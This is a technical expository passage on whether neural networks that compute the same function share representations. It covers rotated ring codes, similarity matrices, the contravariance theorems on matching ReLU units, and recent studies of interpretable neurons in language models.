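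Whether an observer sees the effect of p depends on the choice of test stimuli. If two stimuli activate the same two units, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them and does not depend on p. Their similarity depends on p only when they activate different sets of units.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a result about stimuli with a symmetry, such as rotation. Suppose that rotating all the stimuli leaves their distribution unchanged, that the correct answers rotate with them, and that such rotations don't affect the measure of error. Then rotating the code and the readout together leaves the expected error unchanged for any readout. This remains true with noisy neurons if the noise depends only on their activity. It fails if some directions have a special role in the task, for example if upright images need a different response.

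The effect weakens as units are added. If n units with the same broad tuning cover the circle and n is a multiple of four, the cosine between stimuli 90° apart varies over a range of

(2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for 16. But more units do not help if each one also responds to a narrower range of stimuli. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect stimuli that vary in more dimensions to need exponentially more units.

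### Training does not choose an angle

In a linear autoencoder, weight decay fixes all the similarities. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained ReLU autoencoders with weight decay on two-dimensional random inputs with no preferred direction. With four hidden units, stochastic gradient descent found the evenly spaced code, but the code's angle did not settle. Different runs ended with different similarity matrices, and the matrix kept drifting as training continued.

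Weight decay doesn't favor one angle over another, because rotating a unit's weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. The sum of squared activities, which is the other sum that defines the minimum-norm solutions, doesn't depend on p either.

Training can also make a large hidden layer behave like a small one. With 15 units and very noisy training on one example at a time, the units gathered into four perpendicular directions, and the arrangement kept drifting. With batches of 100 examples, the units stayed spread out. Adding a penalty on total activity, to imitate the energy used in firing, then left only four units active, oriented at a different angle in each run.

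Such a penalty cannot determine the angle if the stimuli cover the circle continuously and evenly, because turning the code then only changes which stimulus produces which activity. With a finite set of stimuli, the penalty does depend on the angle. If the training data consist only of the four test stimuli, the total activity for each is cos p + sin p, which is 1 at p = 0° and 1.41 at 45°. The penalty is lowest at multiples of 90°, which all give the same similarity matrix, so the representation becomes task-specific. With eight evenly spaced stimuli, the average activity varies only between 1.21 and 1.31, so the penalty depends much less on the angle.

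Earlier models of drift explained how activity could change while the similarity matrix stayed constant. In some recordings from the cortex, however, the matrix also changes over time. The ring code shows that the matrix can change without a change in function, provided the stimuli have a symmetry that the task respects.

### Rotated images

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Training included weight decay, a penalty on activity and a little noise in the weights. The hidden units came to respond to limited ranges of rotation, which roughly covered the circle. The researchers estimated each network's angle from these ranges and reported the following correlations for networks with 15 active units:

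| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Size of the angle and similarity of two images 25° apart | 0.76 |
| Angle and reconstruction error | 0.03 |
| Difference in angle and centred kernel alignment between two networks | −0.91 |

The angle therefore accounted for much of the disagreement between networks but had no clear relationship to their performance. The alignment scores were calculated from matrices of cosines, and without that normalisation the last correlation was weaker (−0.56). Braun and colleagues' result that weight noise selects a unique similarity matrix evidently does not hold for these nonlinear networks.

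The researchers used only one character, which had little symmetry. They also showed that the similarities in three pretrained vision models depend on the starting angle of a series of rotated images. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary object recognition does not treat all orientations alike, so the different versions of the series need not be functionally equivalent.

### What equal and unequal matrices indicate

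If two similarity matrices are equal, one hidden layer is a rotation or reflection of the other on the test inputs, so a readout of one layer can be rotated or reflected to compute the same function from the other. Almudévar and Ortega tested a looser version of this in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They trained a map from one network's layer into another's and measured how much of its accuracy the second network kept. As the similarity of two layers approached its maximum, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1, but many dissimilar layers also kept that much.

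Networks with equal matrices can still compute different functions, as the copying adder and the copying subtractor do. To infer which function a linear network actually computes, an observer also needs to know how training selected the solution.

| What the observer knows about two linear networks | If the matrices are equal | If the matrices differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both fit their data as well as possible | The functions may be the same or different | The functions may be the same or different |
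| Both are minimum representation-norm solutions | The outputs match up to a rotation or reflection | The outputs differ |
| Both are minimum weight-norm solutions for the same inputs | The outputs match up to a rotation or reflection | The outputs differ |

Even in the favourable cases, the similarity matrix does not fully determine the function. For example, a minimal network that outputs the sum of its inputs has the same similarity matrix as one that outputs minus the sum.

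For ring codes, a difference between similarity matrices indicates a difference in function only after the observer has ruled out a rotation of the ring. If the test stimuli are closely and evenly spaced, the observer can check for a rotation by shifting the rows and columns of one matrix together to see whether it matches the other. This requires knowing the symmetry, which is easy for a ring of angles but hard for natural images. Subtracting the similarity that comes from the inputs, a correction designed for other confounds, does not help because that similarity is the same at every angle.

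### Networks trained under similar constraints

A random walk can visit solutions that training would never reach, so it may exaggerate the problem for real networks. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* notes that most of the best solutions for deep linear networks do not have matching hidden layers, although those with the smallest gradient penalty do. If two networks share an architecture, a data set and a training procedure, training may well favor the same kind of solution in both, which would make a difference between their hidden similarities more informative.

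Trained networks often have similar representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists reports of this across random starts, widths, architectures and even training tasks, but notes that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the similarity measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for two common distortions and proposes that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, that is, on which inputs lie closest to one another. Turning a ring code would largely preserve these neighbourhoods, since nearby stimuli stay close at every angle.

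Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, suggest that such convergence may reflect real limits on which solutions are efficient, produce the right behaviour or are easy to learn. A less encouraging explanation they offer is that all the networks represent the easiest features most strongly. In the experiments they describe, networks learned to classify inputs by an easy linear feature, a hard nonlinear one, or both. Networks that had learned both looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy feature and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. These networks came from ordinary training, so comparisons can mislead for trained networks as well as for hand-built ones.

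A shared final stage of training may not be enough to make representations converge either. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gave pairs of image classifiers the same starting weights and taught them two groups of digits in opposite orders. Both then received identical training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the final accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but centred kernel alignment, averaged over two layers, was only about 0.86. In five pairs given 50,000 steps of shared training, it was 0.81. The networks in the 16 matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of test images, so their functions were close but not identical. Mutlu also trained the networks without weight decay, and in linear networks it is weight decay that erases the influence of the starting weights.

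Wider networks may learn more similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports this for networks trained on synthetic data. It also describes image classifiers that performed about equally well but had very dissimilar two-dimensional representations. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every run, while some other classes changed position between runs.

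Repeat runs of the same network give a useful baseline, since a difference between two designs means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of one design. Neuroscientists similarly treat the agreement between two people's brain activity as the best score a model could reach. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model can reach this score and still lack important parts of the computation, because two brains may carry out those parts in ways that do not predict each other.

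## What can be said about individual neurons and features

Most selection rules fix the hidden representation of a linear network only up to a rotation or reflection. That is enough for comparing inputs, but people who interpret networks usually want to know what a particular hidden unit (a neuron) responds to, or which direction in the hidden layer (a feature) stands for some property of the input. A rotation can change the answer to either question.

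### A 45-degree rotation

A hidden layer might have two units, the first active for red things and the second for round things. Rotating the layer's activity by 45° turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

| Input | Original activity | Rotated activity |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Blue ball | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Red ball | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In both versions the red square and the blue ball are perpendicular and 1.41 apart, and the red ball lies at 45° to each. A readout can detect red in both, with weights (1, 0) in the original layer and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one.

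In the rotated layer, however, the first unit encodes the difference between redness and roundness, and the second encodes their sum. Switching off the first unit in the original layer removes colour and leaves shape, but switching it off in the rotated layer gives the red square and the blue ball the same representation.

| A rotation preserves | A rotation changes |
|---|---|
| Distances, angles and any clusters based on them | The activity of a given unit |
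| The spectrum, meaning the singular values of the activity | Sparsity, meaning how many units are inactive for a typical input |
| The predictions of a ridge-penalised linear readout | The predictions of a readout with a penalty on absolute weights |
| The angle between two feature directions | The coordinates of a feature direction |

Rotating the readout weights along with the activity changes neither the predictions nor the sum of squared weights, so the best ridge readout makes the same predictions as before. Rotation does change a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which rises from 1 to 1.41 for the red readout.

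A researcher can therefore use labelled examples to find the direction for red in either layer, but inspecting the units one at a time will reveal a unit for red only in the original layer.

### What can single out axes

The most common reason some axes are special is that a nonlinear function is applied to each unit separately. Suppose the two units are ReLUs and we rotate the layer before they act. The rotation takes the blue ball's (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLUs turn that into (0, 0.71). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), so the next layer can't undo the change. The next layer can still undo a reordering of the units or a positive rescaling of any of them.

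Penalties can also single out axes, but which axes depends on the penalty. A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute activities favours the units for red and round, because that sum is 4 for the original layer in the table, 4.24 for the rotated one, and no less than 4 at any other angle. Unequal penalties on squared activity, like those that led linear autoencoders to recover principal components, favour the rotated layer. With penalties of 0.2 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second, the total penalty is 0.6 for the original layer and 0.5 for the rotated one.

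The axes that sparsity favours also depend on how often each input occurs. If red balls are three times as common as each of the other two inputs, the sum becomes 8 for the unrotated layer and 7.07 for the rotated one, so sparsity favours the rotated layer. Sparse units therefore need not correspond to the properties a person would name.

The optimiser may matter too. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so unlike plain gradient descent, it does not treat all directions in a layer alike. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus describe how the scales of this vector's dimensions vary widely, although in theory no dimension should matter more than another. Researchers at Anthropic had ruled out several other explanations and suspected that Adam was the cause.

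### When linear agreement forces units to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that a unit-wise nonlinearity can force two networks to have matching units. They start from the contravariance principle, an earlier proposal that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them resemble each other more.

The comparison between networks uses the values that enter the nonlinearity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the values in one into the values in the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one is a multiple of a single unit in the other. A 45° rotation between two layers gives only weak alignment.

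The theorem concerns used axes. A ReLU unit's boundary is the set of inputs at which its incoming value is zero. The unit is used if:

- the task's inputs fall on both sides of its boundary;
- the next layer gives it a nonzero weight;
- no other unit in the layer has the same boundary.

A unit that is positive for every input only passes on a linear function, so the task doesn't need the unit's nonlinearity.

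Suppose networks A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and that the units under comparison are used in both. Then every used unit of A in the earlier layer is a multiple of some unit of B. The proof follows the kinks in the function that leads from the earlier layer to the later one:

1. When an input crosses the boundary of a used unit in A, the slope of the next layer's values jumps, because the unit switches on or off.
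2. The next layer of B is a linear map of the next layer of A, plus a shift. Such a map can't create a jump in slope, and because it loses no information it can't remove one.
3. The two networks therefore have kinks at the same inputs. B has kinks only at the boundaries of its own units, so each used boundary in A coincides with one in B.
4. Each unit's incoming value is a linear function plus a constant. Two such functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other.

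Suppose two neurons in network A have values z₁ and z₂ before the activation function, and the corresponding values in network B are the same ones rotated by 45°. A's outputs would have kinks along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and B's would have them along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. A linear map of the outputs cannot move a kink, so the next layers of the two networks could not compute the same values.

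The multiple may be negative, in which case the two units share a boundary but are active on opposite sides of it, and an observer would describe them as responding to opposite things. Yamins and Nayebi give a similar proof, based on curvature, for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. For softplus, the matched values must be equal.

A further theorem assumes only that the two networks agree at the last layer compared. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates or cancels what other units do, their units also match in every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread of agreement zippering. It can fail only for a set of weights with probability zero under a continuous distribution.

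### How much "minimal" and "hard" carry

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can solve it. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the units in a layer of d units match, so a task counts as hard only relative to the layer's width. For example, a task that needs 200 units guarantees a match for every unit in a layer of 200, but for only a fifth of the units in a layer of 1,000.

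Having nonlinear units does not guarantee that m is above zero. The four ReLU units in Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's ring network come in opposite pairs whose kinks cancel. A linear network could do the same task, so m is zero.

Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or even high in real networks, partly because language models keep improving as they grow. This improvement shows that extra capacity is useful, but not that the task forces each layer to use most of its units. They suggest estimating m by pruning units or by retraining narrower networks.

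Agreement at the last layer is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it has to hold across a whole region of inputs. The XOR task, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, shows what can happen otherwise. Here are two networks that solve it with two ReLU units each, which is the smallest possible number:

| Input | Target | Difference network: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Counting network: ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
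|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The difference network, with readout (1, 1), and the counting network, with readout (1, −2), both give the right answer for all four inputs. No linear map takes the counting network's hidden layer to the difference network's, because the counting network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activity, while the difference network gives them perpendicular activity vectors. The theorem does not apply because the networks compute different functions between the four inputs. At (½, ½), for example, the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

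Ordinary training also produces such disagreements. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random initial weights and obtained six solutions, which fell into two families. The families computed different functions, and their similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated.

When networks agree only approximately, the guarantee weakens for layers further from the output. Yamins and Nayebi's bound multiplies the error at the last layer by a factor for each layer it passes through on the way back to the layer of interest. Suppose this factor is 2 in each of ten layers, the layer of interest has 1,000 units, and a match requires an accuracy of 0.9. The bound then guarantees matches only if the error at the last layer is below about 0.003. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for any real architecture.

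The exceptions with probability zero could also matter, because training doesn't draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason for training to favour them, but acknowledge that the question is open. A similar problem applies to minimality. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's experiments, noisy training made 15 units cluster around four directions, producing many near-duplicates, which random weights would almost never do.

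### Correcting similarity matrices for redundant units

Two networks can have matching units but different similarity matrices. The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per unit, so a unit that appears four times counts four times. Suppose we replace the unit for red with four copies and divide its readout weight among them. The outputs stay the same, but the cosine between the red ball and the red square rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and the cosine between the red ball and the blue ball falls to 0.45.

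Theiss and colleagues split the similarity matrix of such a network into an essential part, from units the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from units whose effects cancel. Yamins and Nayebi use this split to define a corrected matrix. They merge duplicate units, remove units that cancel, scale each remaining unit's vector of activities across the inputs to length 1, and average the units' contributions. In the example, this restores both cosines to 0.71. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at successive layers and satisfy the theorem's other conditions, their corrected matrices are identical.

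This correction gives every remaining unit the same weight, however little it affects the output. An alternative, based on the minimum representation-norm rule, weights each unit by the size of its activity times the size of its readout weights. Both methods require the readout weights to identify which units cancel, and neuroscientists who record from a sample of neurons rarely have the equivalent information.

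### Recurrent networks trained on one task

Experiments on recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves at every time step, offer a test of whether harder tasks produce more similar solutions. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, report on 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from movements. They trained 50 networks in each condition until the error was near its floor, and measured how much the networks varied in three respects:

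- **Behaviour:** the responses to sequences twice as long as those in training.
- **Dynamics:** the way hidden activity evolves over time, compared for the whole population of units.
- **Weights:** the distance between the recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering of the units.

They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay or adding a further objective.

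| Change | Variety in behaviour | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Stronger feature learning | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Wider network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Huang and Rajan held the strength of feature learning, also called rich learning, constant when they varied the network's width, because widening a network normally makes its learning lazier.

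The results for dynamics support the contravariance principle, but they don't show that single units match, because the measure compares whole populations. The results for weights are harder to explain. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the greater variety in weights to reordered, rescaled, redundant or unused units. Of these, only redundant and unused units could explain Huang and Rajan's results, because their measure ignores the order of the units and their networks use the tanh function, which does not permit free rescaling. Sign flips, which tanh does permit, could also contribute. Huang and Rajan suggest instead that solutions to harder tasks lie further apart in the space of weights, and that the weights move further from their random starting values to reach them.

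The theory also does not explain the effect of width. Adding units to a layer lowers m/d for a fixed task, which weakens the guarantee, yet wider networks were more alike in every respect.

Trained networks may also agree because training favors one solution, even though the task allows others. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks in the ordinary way to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 found essentially the same solution, in which activity moves along a line of nearly stationary points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity, leaving out the part that drives the output. This network solved the task with oscillations instead. On some tasks, such alternatives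 did better than the ordinary solutions under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that ordinary training sometimes produces different internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent runs.

### Interpretable neurons in language models

In transformers, the word "neuron" usually refers to a hidden unit of an MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Yamins and Nayebi extend their theorems to these units and to attention heads, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. They argue that researchers who looked for matching coordinates in the residual streams of vision transformers were testing the wrong part of the network.

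For several years, most researchers thought that even MLP neurons were poor units of study, because many seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads them across shared neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

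In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and about 7% had two related ones. A 2023 project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers.

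Three other studies point the same way:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated until one sees that it adds the name "John" in both cases.
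- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
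- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

Since rotation generally destroys sparsity, these results are evidence that the neuron axes are special in the models studied. The models may still use many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A test of the 90% figure is planned. Neurons are also not the best basis in every network. In the image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*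 found that principal components were more complete and easier to understand than neurons.

### Why another training run may produce different neurons

A neuron can have a short, accurate description and still have no counterpart in another network. This is true of every hidden unit in the two XOR networks. In the difference network, one unit detects that only the first input is on, and the other detects that only the second is on. In the counting network, one unit counts the inputs that are on, and the other detects that both are on.

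A model's size can also change which neurons appear. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable throughout. But where a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars, so the neurons of the two versions can't match one to one.

Fine-tuning provides only weak evidence about whether separate training runs produce similar neurons. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reuse the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so we would expect this reuse even if a new run from random weights would produce different neurons.

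Evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks have matching individual neurons. Yamins and Nayebi cite comparisons of vision networks in which one-to-one matching of units succeeds more often than chance. They also cite a 2020 study in which language models of different architectures had similar layers but different individual neurons. A more direct test would be to train one language model twice from different random starts, pair up the MLP neurons using one set of texts, and check on new texts whether the paired neurons still respond to the same things and have the same effects on the output.
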